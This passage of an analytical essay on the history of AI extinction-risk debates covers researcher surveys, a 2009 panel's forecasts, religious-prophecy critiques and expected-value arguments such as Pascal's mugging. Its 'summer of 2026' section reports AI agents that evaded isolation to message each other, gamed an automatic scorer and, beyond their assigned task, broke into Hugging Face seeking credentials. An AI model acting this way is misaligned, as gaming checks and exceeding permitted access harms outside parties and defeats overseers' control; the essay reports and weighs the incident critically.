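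Thomas Dietterich, who had been at Asilomar and later became AAAI's president, declined to take part in the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at everything. He didn't think most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders already worried about extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth finding out whether most researchers thought the risk was real, and that she had written one of the best pieces against the idea that AI will cause human extinction.

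Dietterich is right that an average of guesses isn't an analysis, but his objection applies more strongly to the panel he sat on, whose 25 members gave no figures and published no analysis. The surveys can't establish that the chance of extinction is 10 percent. They do show that many researchers who publish at the main conferences no longer share the comfort that Horvitz and Selman described, so it is wrong to say now that only outsiders worry about extinction.

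The surveys don't show a field in panic. In the latest round, 34 percent of respondents said faster global progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34 percent said slower progress would. The spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, was a substantial or extreme concern for 83 percent, and a powerful AI with badly set goals was for 46 percent. Portfolio also cites a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words. Only 3 percent named existential risk.

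### The summer of 2026

The panel made two predictions that people can now check, one of them about misuse. Its members expected that criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI in malware, or to study individuals and organisations and then act against them in secret. They knew of no such case in 2009 and wanted research on defences before there was one. This was a good forecast, and criminals now use synthetic voices to impersonate people, as the researchers had told Markoff they might.

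The panel also predicted that people would probably not lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The best test of this so far came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the agents' messages and reasoning, and they described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

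OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack into software set up for the purpose. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Because of errors in the test, many had tasks that nobody could complete, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. They had already found a way to produce correct-looking answers within hours, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents didn't need the attack even to fool the scorer.

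The hacking was roughly what the panel had imagined in 2009, except that the panel had expected a person to be behind it, and nobody told these agents to attack anyone. The chairs never defined a "large-scale" loss of control, so it is impossible to say whether this was one, but hundreds of agents acting together for days against a real company is more than the report would have led a reader to expect. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

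The incident also undermines one of the contrasts with 1975. Selman had observed in his slides that DNA experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, which made it easier for biologists to agree on containment. AI experiments did not seem to pose such risks at the time, but one has now harmed people outside the laboratory. Horvitz's passing remark about high-security laboratories now looks more practical than anything in the report he published a month later.

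This supports the early steps of the Institute's argument about extinction. The agents had a goal that nobody would call evil, a passing score on a test, and pursued it by breaking rules and seeking access to other people's computers. Some sought credentials and infrastructure they could share. Omohundro expected similar behavior from his chess robot. This is also better evidence than the earlier scenarios in which researchers staged a choice for a model, because OpenAI was not testing whether its agents would attack an outside company.

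Other details fit the argument less well. Omohundro's robot protects itself so that it can keep playing, but some of these agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings in a separate post, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they did a great deal to deceive the scorer. The agents did not try to take over anything larger than they needed for the test. Nothing in the investigation suggests that they could have survived a determined effort to shut them down, let alone killed anyone. The later steps of the argument, from a machine that ignores its instructions to one that nobody can stop, are as untested as before.

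The investigators also saw only part of what happened. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Greenblatt noted that, by OpenAI's account, agents were already communicating through unauthorised message boards during training in May, and the break-in to the company's own systems continued after 13 July. Both fell outside the inquiry, but they matter for Goertzel's hope that early systems would reveal their faults while people could still correct them. The faults did come to light, and OpenAI let outsiders publish them, but only after the behaviour had gone on for about two months and reached another company's computers.

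Some researchers drew much stronger conclusions that September. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". They may be right, but the Hugging Face break-in alone doesn't establish a 10 percent chance of extinction. Such an estimate also depends on how capable the next systems will be and how quickly developers will learn to control them, and researchers disagree about those questions as much as they did at Asilomar.

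## The comparison with religious prophecy

When Horvitz made his remark about the Rapture in 2009, people were already calling the Singularity "the rapture of the geeks". The joke reflected a serious accusation that believers had taken the old story of the end of the world, replaced God with a computer, and convinced themselves that the result was science. In 2007 and 2008 a magazine editor, a blogger and a scholar of religion each developed a version of this complaint, but only the blogger was arguing with people from the Singularity Institute's circle.

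### Hoping to live forever

Glenn Zorpette's introduction to the special report in IEEE Spectrum is mostly about death. People have always longed to escape it, he wrote, and many singularitarians thought they would do so by uploading their minds into computers. Zorpette accepted more of their case than his tone suggests. He considered the brain a very odd kind of computer and thought a machine would eventually be able to do everything a brain does, including being conscious. But he objected to the timetable, arguing that a conscious machine in 400 years would be no use to people afraid of dying, so believers needed one within about 25 years and had predicted it for a period "so conveniently short" that they might live to benefit.

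That is a fair reason for suspicion, since people are quick to believe what they would like to be true. Zorpette's argument against the prediction itself was weaker. He asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people then alive would live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." His suspicion also applies only to hopes, and a wish to live forever doesn't explain why anyone would believe that a machine will kill everyone.

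Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made the comparison more exact. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. Believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected God to give them purified bodies to live in it. Geraci found the same elements in popular books about robotics and AI, whose authors were frustrated with bodily life and looked forward to copying their minds into a virtual world, where they would be immortal because a copied mind can be copied again. Geraci and Robinson later named Moravec and Kurzweil as the main authors Geraci had in mind, and the Book of Revelation as one of the texts he compared them with.

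An apocalypse in the original sense, like the Rapture, was good news for believers. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci explained that God was promising a new world to people suffering in this one. Like Horvitz's remark, his account therefore fits the Institute's warning poorly, but it does fit the Institute's hopes. A Friendly AI would be a sort of redeemer, because it would be immensely powerful and devoted to human welfare.

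In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci claimed that belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds resulted from religious beliefs that pervade Western culture. In a 2018 essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, he wrote that the parallels "call into question" the predictions themselves, because no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. But he admitted that a chart of technical progress is better evidence than a religious vision, and his reasons for distrusting the chart did not depend on the comparison with religion. He argued that exponential growth cannot last, and that anyone who extends a trend line will miss surprises and economic limits.

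Geraci judged in 2018 that Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. As an example, he noted that Kurzweil's team at Google was working on software that suggested short replies to emails. He is still right about the promise of eternal life through uploading, which nobody has achieved. But machines have advanced a great deal since 2018, and the prophecy's prediction of powerful machines now looks closer.

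### Monks and angels

Dale Carrico, who wrote the blog Amor Mundi, objected to what he called "superlative" talk about technology. In *Still More on Superlativity*, Carrico (2007) explained that he meant talk that treated technology as if it developed by itself and gave it a "sublime significance". He didn't mean talk of big changes, which he also expected. In his view, superlative talk borrowed religious images and met needs that people usually turn to religion for, such as the need for a deeper meaning. He also thought it encouraged groupthink and a craving for authority, and often came with contempt for the body and for other people's ways of life. Carrico, a cheerful atheist, was worried about authoritarian politics and had no quarrel with ordinary churchgoers.

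Nick Tarleton, a singularitarian whose comment had prompted the post, agreed that it is usually safe to dismiss ideas that sound religious. But he wrote that reality is "under no obligation" to follow that rule, and that a technology doesn't become impossible because some people worship it. He thought that whether a small group could build a powerful AGI was largely a technical question, and that Carrico was dodging it.

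Carrico replied that monks who debated how many angels could stand on the head of a pin were also having a technical discussion, with clever participants and moments of real insight. He thought people could judge the worth of that discussion without joining the monastery, and he felt the same about singularitarians "calculating the Robot God odds".

The comparison assumes that AGI is like an angel, which is what Carrico needed to show. Showing it would have required the kind of technical argument he was refusing to give. One of his supporters, posting as jimf, did offer a reason, which was that nobody had demonstrated the plausibility of AGI to the satisfaction of the intellectual world at large. That was true in 2007 and a good ground for doubt. Another reader asked in what year it would have been useful to start discussing nuclear weapons in public, and the answer is presumably some time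 before everyone agreed that they would work.

### Homeopathy and antibiotics

A few days later, in the comments under Carrico's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a commenter called "Utilitarian" listed ten points from Carrico's writing and answered each. The eighth was that singularitarians were religious cultists. Utilitarian conceded some similarity of motive, but said people also take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar motives, and critics could just as easily compare environmentalism, socialism or the animal welfare movement to religion. Utilitarian therefore argued that the singularitarians' claims had to be judged on their substance, and thought they were vastly better supported than any religious claim.

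Steve Rayner's talk in Oxford the next year shows how easily people can find such similarities. According to the abstract on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* page, prophecies of doom typically involve a force greater than human beings and a demand that people mend their ways. Rayner thought modern worries about catastrophe kept these features despite their claimed scientific basis. No doubt they do, but warnings about rising sea levels have both features too, as does the Book of Revelation, so the features don't help anyone decide which warnings to believe.

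But the comparison with medicine leaves out the testing that gives people good reason to trust antibiotics, which would have exposed a failure. Jimf replied that surface plausibility was not enough, and that nobody inside the movement was analysing the substance impartially "because of the cultism". He quoted a definition of a cult as a group whose leader is unchallengeable and considered infallible.

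Utilitarian couldn't find such a leader. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the others often criticised one another, although three of them had more than their share of uncritical fans. Utilitarian hoped the Institute might become a nucleus for much of the world's best relevant brainpower, and jimf asked whether he realised how much that sounded like "cultspeak". It does sound somewhat like it, but Utilitarian also said that anyone who lost confidence in these people's competence could put the money elsewhere, for instance into university posts in machine ethics. Cult members don't usually have an alternative in mind. By the end the two had at least narrowed the dispute. Utilitarian argued that these were able people, so the charge against them had to be "bias rather than lack of ability".

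Yudkowsky responded on Overcoming Bias that December, arguing that flying-saucer cults would exist whether or not aliens did, so the cults are no evidence against aliens. He added that even a true idea attracts foolish supporters, and that an honest critic takes on the best supporters. In another post that month, he conceded that every cause, however good, tends to turn into a cult unless its members keep working against it. In one of his two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the one on biases, he also complained that the words "end of the world" remind people of myth and prophecy, so that they judge human extinction as a story and forget that it consists of deaths.

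### Hughes's four biases

The most useful treatment of the subject came from James Hughes, a director of the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome human limits. His chapter, *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), to which Yudkowsky also contributed. Hughes defined millennialism as the expectation that the world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one. He found it in Europe, India and China, and also in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which did not involve the supernatural.

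Hughes borrowed three types of millennialist from Christian theology, who differ in what they think people need to do. *Premillennialists* expect everything to get much worse until a rescue that they can neither hasten nor prevent. His examples include the followers of William Miller, who in the nineteenth century matched current events to a timetable in the Book of Revelation, and Marxists who wait for capitalism to destroy itself. *Amillennialists* think the perfect order has already begun, whether in the Church or, for some foreign admirers, in Mao's China. *Postmillennialists* believe people must build the better world themselves, a belief that inspired campaigners against slavery and also inspires people who want a theocracy.

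Believers of any type usually expect a happy ending. Even in the Norse myth of Ragnarok, where gods and humans are defeated, a new earth rises afterwards. According to Hughes, the idea of a final catastrophe with nothing after it became popular only in more secular times, and new versions have multiplied since the invention of nuclear weapons. This history makes it harder to trace the Institute's warning back to the Bible.

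Hughes then described four biases to watch for. He was careful to add that each of the attitudes involved is sometimes correct:

| Bias | What it leads people to assume | When the attitude is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian optimism | History is heading for a wonderful outcome | The end of the Cold War, when hope was understandable |
| Apocalyptic pessimism | History is heading for a cataclysm | The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 |
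| Fatalism | Nothing people do will change the outcome | A burst of gamma rays from colliding stars |
| Messianism | One person, group or project has a unique part in saving the world | The careers of people like Gandhi and Einstein |

Premillennialists are especially prone to fatalism, while movements that form around a leader involve messianism. Hughes thought all four biases made people underestimate politics and collective action. People in these movements also divide the world into friends and enemies, and treat friends with the wrong version of the faith as the worst enemies, which in extreme cases has led to murder.

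Hughes didn't want people to stop talking about catastrophe, because fear can be useful. In one of his examples, programmers in the late 1990s warned that old software, which stored years as two digits, would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Some Christians took this for a sign of the end times, and some secular people bought generators and guns. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and preparations, and 1 January 2000 was uneventful. Many analysts credited the repairs, although whether they were worth the cost is still disputed. The response was worse in his other example, in which the US government concentrated on bioterrorism after the attacks of September 2001 and gave less attention to natural epidemics such as pandemic flu, which he considered more likely and more deadly.

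Hughes's remedy was self-examination, or "historically informed cognitive therapy". He wanted anyone who thinks about catastrophes to ask whether they are ignoring evidence that contradicts their mood, and how political action might change the outcome. The advice is sensible, but he gave no procedure for applying it. He admitted that two people can accept his list of biases and still disagree about whether a particular estimate shows one of them. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone could do the exercise sincerely and remain just as convinced.

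Cannon (2008), one of the first people to recommend the chapter, turned the four biases into advice for his fellow Mormons in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*. He pointed out to the fatalists among them that scripture sometimes treats a dark prophecy as a warning, meant to get people to work against the future it describes. Such a prophecy is conditional, much as the Institute's warning was. Zorpette and Carrico both treated religious belief about the future as cruder than this.

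By Hughes's standards the Institute was not fatalistic, since it thought careful design could prevent the disaster. Anissimov's claim that things were more likely to go wrong than right might count as pessimistic. But the Institute should have worried most about messianism, because it was a tiny charity that thought the survival of humanity might depend on a problem almost nobody else was studying. Tarleton also told Carrico that concentrating on AI could be justified even "to the exclusion of better-staffed activities (like politics)", which is close to the neglect of politics that Hughes described as a symptom. Tarleton's reasoning has some merit, because one more person makes more difference in a neglected field, but it works only if the field is also important.

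### Where origins matter

The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea for the structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream doesn't count against the structure, because other chemists could check it. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot would likewise be no worse if he had taken it from the Book of Revelation, since a reader can follow each step and look for a mistake.

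Readers can't check an estimate step by step, as they can an argument. When someone who has studied a danger for years puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent without showing how, others can rely only on that person's judgement. If the person would probably have believed in a coming catastrophe anyway, the estimate is much weaker evidence. The religious comparison therefore does little to weaken the argument that AGI *might* end humanity, but it does more to weaken the step from *might* to *probably*, which Goertzel had already questioned.

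Critics would still have to show that the bias existed, and several kinds of evidence would help:

- *Dates.* Hughes cited the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noted that most predictions of electronic transcendence fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime. If people of 30 and people of 60 both expect the great event shortly before they die, their wishes are probably influencing the date. It would also be telling if they learned nothing from dates that passed, as some religious movements have managed to do. Utilitarian complained that Goertzel had been visibly miscalibrated about AI for years.
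- *Absurd claims that nobody challenges.* Jimf recalled a man on an Institute-linked mailing list who announced in 2004 that he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI at home. Nobody on the list seemed to find this outrageous. Jimf was quoting from memory and declined to look the message up, but if he remembered it correctly, it is good evidence of a group that had lost its sense of proportion. Utilitarian agreed that the real chance was close to zero.
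- *The treatment of dissent.* Jimf claimed that believers waved away or shouted down technical criticism from outside. The record of the next few years is mixed. Yudkowsky debated Hanson at length, and Goertzel's essay found defenders on LessWrong, but Goertzel had also met people who assumed that anyone who disagreed hadn't read enough.
- *Converts without a motive.* If the belief came only from a hunger for meaning, it should have stayed among people who had that hunger. But many of the AI researchers who found the warnings alarmist in 2009 took them more seriously a few years later, once machines had begun to see and hear. A sudden need for religion is a poor explanation for that timing.

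The early circle was probably somewhat biased, and its members' confidence deserved less weight for that reason. It is much harder to say how much less, since most of the evidence about the group's habits comes from people who were arguing with it.

### TESCREAL

Writers still make the comparison. In a February 2026 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot applied Geraci's pattern of upheaval followed by a new Eden to current talk about AI. The best-known recent version of the comparison is "TESCREAL", an acronym that the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These range from a wish to enhance human beings to the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations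 in ethics.

Torres was once a longtermist and now considers the whole TESCREAL bundle dangerous. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* quotes Torres describing it as "a new, secular religion" invented by atheists who missed the meaning and hope of the old religions. Like Hughes earlier, Torres worries about what believers would be willing to do if the end can justify the means and the end is paradise.

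Ozy Brennan thinks the label is useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that the future will soon get very strange and that AI will largely decide how it goes. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose similarities would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs must hold them all, when plenty of people worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres has drawn finer distinctions elsewhere, in Beard and Torres (2024), which divides the study of existential risk into three waves: the first openly transhumanist, the second longtermist, and the third influenced by fields such as disaster studies and environmental science.

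Brennan answers the charge of religion by saying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. Brennan also finds little evidence that anyone has acted on the frightening conclusions Torres draws. The behaviour Torres lists as suspicious, such as raising funds and advising governments, is common to every social movement. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI may cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. This is still a good reply, and Utilitarian made it about seventeen years earlier.

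Torres's own views would not pass the test either. Torres believes that if technology keeps advancing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". They want people to slow or stop innovation and to live in "attunement to nature". A scholar with Geraci's training could easily find a fallen world, a coming doom and a restored garden in these views, but that resemblance wouldn't make Torres wrong about technology.

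### Becker and Ćirković

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, attacked much the same targets in *More Everything Forever* (2025), whose subtitle calls Silicon Valley's plans for the future a "crusade". The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who had edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, wrote a very hostile review, *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by dismissing superintelligent AI as an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. He argues that nobody needs insurance against vampires, and that impossibility "squares badly with fear-mongering". He thus accuses a critic of the warnings of fear-mongering, a charge usually made against the people giving them.

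If Becker does want regulation for that purpose, he has contradicted himself. But Ćirković also describes Becker's main thesis as being that people who work on existential dangers are themselves dangerous, which is consistent with thinking the dangers imaginary. Ćirković includes witches in his list of things that would be worth fearing if they existed. People who feared witches did great harm through witch-hunts, even though witches did not exist.

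Ćirković also speculates about Becker's state of mind to explain his views, suggesting that something, perhaps the rise of private space companies, "so thoroughly terrified" him that he gave up rational discussion. Critics of the singularity had been explaining their opponents' views in the same way since 2007. Such speculation does little to help readers assess claims about Mars colonies or AI.

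The two men are closer on AI itself than the review's tone suggests. Ćirković defends the study of existential risk in general, but he calls the idea that advanced AI will exterminate people "unsupported nonsense" and dangerous "crying wolf", because new forms of life don't usually wipe out the old ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved, and birds prospered alongside mammals. This is at least a substantive argument, but his examples are large groups, each with a vast number of species. Humans are a single species, and a single species can disappear when a more capable one arrives, as the dodo did within a century of first encountering sailors.

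## Small probabilities and enormous stakes

When people said an AI disaster was unlikely, the Singularity Institute's supporters replied that even a small chance mattered because so many lives were at stake. Critics suspected a trick, because multiplying a large enough loss by almost any guess at its probability gives a frightening number.

The supporters relied on *expected value*, which you calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a ferry carrying 500 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance, on each crossing, of sinking and killing everyone on board. The expected loss is half a life per crossing, so a regulator could reasonably make the owner pay for repairs, even though the ferry will almost certainly arrive. In 2010 there were nearly 7 billion people, so a 1 percent chance that AI would kill everyone meant an expected loss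 of nearly 70 million lives. The arithmetic is the same, but the regulator can estimate the probability from records of how often ferries sink, and no such records existed for AI.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom made the stakes much larger by including future people. In *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 article in the philosophy journal Utilitas, he estimated how many people could live in our local supercluster of galaxies if humanity settled it. On his most conservative assumptions, about a hundred trillion potential lives are lost with every second of delay. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10<sup>38</sup> lives a century.

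Bostrom took this as a reason to put safety ahead of speed, though it sounds like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could speed up or slow down the settlement of space by decades at most, whereas extinction would prevent it entirely. If the future could last a billion years, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth 1 percent of that, or 10 million years. Bostrom therefore argued that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. The commenter Utilitarian, who debated with jimf under *The Superlative Summary*, found the article convincing and gave less weight to near-term well-being because of it.

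One objection is moral. A couple who decide against a third child haven't killed anybody, and many people would say the same of humanity if it never settled the stars. Another is that Bostrom's sum assumes that humanity will last for an extremely long time if it survives the present dangers. In 2006 the British government's Stern Review on the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year, or about 9.5 percent a century. If that rate never changed, humanity would last about another 1,000 years on average, and removing one percentage point of risk today would be worth ten years rather than ten million. The philosopher David Thorstad has since developed objections to the size of the stakes at length.

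Bostrom's supporters can reply that the risk should fall once people live around many stars, since few accidents could reach them all. Perhaps it would, but that is another guess, and the answer changes by a factor of a million depending on whether you accept it. Even without that guess, a 1 percent chance of extinction would be reason enough to take AI seriously for the sake of people already alive. The billions who might live in the future matter to the argument mainly when someone claims that preventing extinction is worth more than, for example, preventing malaria.

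### The mugger

Yudkowsky worried about this kind of reasoning before most of his critics did. His October 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging* adapts the wager of the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about receiving it. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill an enormous number of people.

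The stranger's number is easy to write, using a 3, four arrows and another 3. With two arrows, the same notation gives more than seven trillion. With three, it gives a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s tall. Yudkowsky had in mind a formal rule that assigns a claim a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Adding an arrow lengthens the description only slightly, so the probability falls a little while the number of victims grows enormously. Anyone who strictly follows the rule and maximises expected value therefore has to pay the stranger.

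A person would dismiss the stranger's threat, but Yudkowsky was afraid that an AI wouldn't, and that a tiny chance of saving so many people would outweigh everything else in its decisions, including the fate of the Earth. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. One reader suggested that the possibilities cancel out, since paying might just as easily cause the deaths. Another pointed out that whoever names the biggest number can control anyone who takes such threats seriously.

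Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, in the philosophy journal Analysis. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep this promise at 1 in 1,000, so he raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that the bigger promise is less believable, because he doubts the man has that much money.

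The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can give Pascal as many extra days of happy life as he likes. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep such a promise, whatever its size, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal can therefore expect 100 happy days in return for one, and he hands over his wallet. His earlier defence fails because he has agreed to a single probability for promises of any size. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), Jeffrey Sanford Russell continued the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he has miscalculated his expected utilities.

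The people issuing the warnings had described the flaw in print themselves, but they denied that it applied to them. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a post from 18 March 2009, Yudkowsky complained that people hear about a large payoff and dismiss the argument as Pascal's wager. He argued that the wager fails because the probability is tiny and because other gods might punish you for choosing the wrong one, and that a large payoff doesn't make either of these things true. His examples were cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and the possibility of infinite computation. He went on to repeat the point often.

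Yudkowsky was right about the logic. But one of his readers fairly replied that someone who advertises a thousand extra years of life without ever offering a probability invites the comparison. The same applies to anyone who described the stakes of AI without giving the odds. Another reader said that Yudkowsky's own writings had convinced him that a catastrophic singularity was much more likely than a good one. Someone who believes that isn't relying on a tiny probability, but does need a good reason to believe it.

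The chance that one person's donation will make a difference is also tiny, even if the danger is large. A figure of eight lives saved per dollar donated circulated on LessWrong, and one reader thought any reasonable person would consider it a case of Pascal's mugging. When someone else said that the subject required very large numbers, the reply was that this didn't make people any better at multiplying them by very small ones.

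### Acting only on what is probably true

Jimf called talk of existential risk an "invitation to fanaticism" because he considered the technological projections behind it extremely dubious. He quoted a 1959 interview in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that people should act only on what they think is *probably* true, and should hold back when a mistake would be utterly disastrous. Russell gave the example of burning heretics, which he said would have been good if the theology behind it had been completely true, but was bad if there was the slightest chance that the theology was false.

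Utilitarian replied that the rule would forbid most ordinary good works. The chance that one person's political efforts will change a policy is usually closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51, and the same is true of a contribution to malaria or cancer research. Utilitarian also said that substantial spending on the search for dangerous asteroids had begun only after scientists were more certain than they needed to be.

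Jimf then quoted Russell's definition of a fanatic as someone who thinks one matter so important that it outweighs everything else. Russell's example was a person who objects to cruelty to dogs but to no other cruelty. Utilitarian answered that if a million dollars would relieve more than ten times as much poverty in Botswana as in San Francisco, all of it should go to Botswana. Utilitarian admitted that this looks fanatical to most people, but said it doesn't imply that San Franciscans matter less, or that anyone should hate people who disagree.

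Utilitarian's reply works against the first half of Russell's rule, which is far too strict for medical research. The second half is sensible, but neither of them made much of it. If the Institute was wrong, its donors had wasted some money, a far smaller harm than burning a heretic. But the rule would count heavily against using force because of a speculative argument about AI. Carrico came close to this point in the same thread. He did not object to democratic discussion of existential risks, but thought the futurists' preoccupation with extreme dangers was starting to sound like the politics of terror and security and helped to justify concentrated police power.

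Russell's rule also applies to the people building AI. Under the rule, a developer who believes a new machine is safe should still not switch it on if a mistake would be utterly disastrous. Jimf wouldn't have worried about this, because he thought nobody was close to building such a machine.

Utilitarian asked Jimf to put a number on how unlikely "extremely, extremely" was. Jimf thought a number would only provide "a false sense of precision and certainty". That is a real danger, but without a number it's hard to tell whether two people disagree about the technology or about how much risk is acceptable.

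### Working the sums

Some people did give numbers. In 2010 a LessWrong reader posted a list of reasons for doubting the danger, among them that a self-improving AI would keep needing more hardware, so people could simply refuse to give it a credit card. Two days later the same reader had thought of ways that a small software change might suddenly make an AI far more capable, and estimated the risk by multiplying three guesses: a 30 percent chance that at least one of the first couple of dozen takeoffs would be hard, a 10 percent chance that it would happen without adequate safeguards, and a 10 percent chance that the AI would then go rogue. The product was 0.3 percent, which the reader called "completely unacceptable".

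The first row below contains the reader's figures, and the others change one or two of them.

| At least one hard takeoff | No adequate safeguards | Machine goes rogue | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 92% | 10% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 50% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.03% |

The 92 percent comes from another of the reader's guesses, that the *first* takeoff had a 10 percent chance of being hard. If two dozen takeoffs each had an independent 10 percent chance, at least one would almost certainly be hard. By choosing 30 percent instead, the reader was assuming that the takeoffs would mostly turn out alike, or that later ones would be safer. Nothing in the table is unreasonable for 2010, yet the highest answer is 250 times the lowest. The reader was also estimating the chance of a disaster like the one in the 1970 film *Colossus: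 The Forbin Project*, in which a defence computer takes control of the world, so even 0.3 percent was not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

A commenter elsewhere in the discussion estimated what a donation might achieve, assuming a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI over the next century and that spending $10 million a year would reduce that risk by a tenth. The commenter concluded that a billion dollars would save about a million lives at $1,000 each, similar to the best conventional charities. The assumptions actually give about 7 million lives, at roughly $145 each. But if the same spending reduced the risk by only a hundredth of a percent, each life would cost about $145,000. Nobody had any evidence about which reduction was more realistic, so a person could accept the 1 percent estimate and still not know whether to donate.

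A sceptic in the discussion objected to the habit of saying "let's assume" and asked how a 1 percent danger from AI differed from a claim that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the world. Others replied that collisions at much higher energies happen in nature without destroying the world. Astronomers can likewise estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters on the Moon. There was no similar record for self-improving machines. One commenter said that in such a case it was acceptable to make up a number, as long as it expressed what you really believed. This is good advice for making your own decisions, but a made-up number is a poor basis for alarming other people, who may have no reason to accept it.

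### A reasonable person's range

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), the physicist Michael Nielsen divided Vinge's Singularity into three steps. He asked how low or high a probability a reasonable person could assign to each, assuming the earlier steps had happened. He was trying to avoid arguing for any single number.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
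|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| It then rapidly and repeatedly improves itself | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| That transforms the world beyond recognition | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1.2–51% |

The bottom row is the chance of a Singularity, which could be wonderful, so it isn't an estimate of disaster. Nielsen excluded more extreme answers because people are usually too sure of themselves. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. He thought that someone who gave human-level AI a 1 percent chance was claiming an insight into how thought works that nobody yet had. He was struck that even his most stubborn reasonable sceptic gave a chance of 1 in 500.

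One reader worried that this method would give a non-negligible probability to any claim that nobody understood, such as a teacup floating in space. Nielsen answered that we know enough about teacups to justify a very low probability. Very few spacecraft have gone to Saturn, and their engineers controlled weight so tightly that they would have noticed an extra teacup. He didn't think anyone had comparable knowledge about AI.

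### How extra steps shrink the answer

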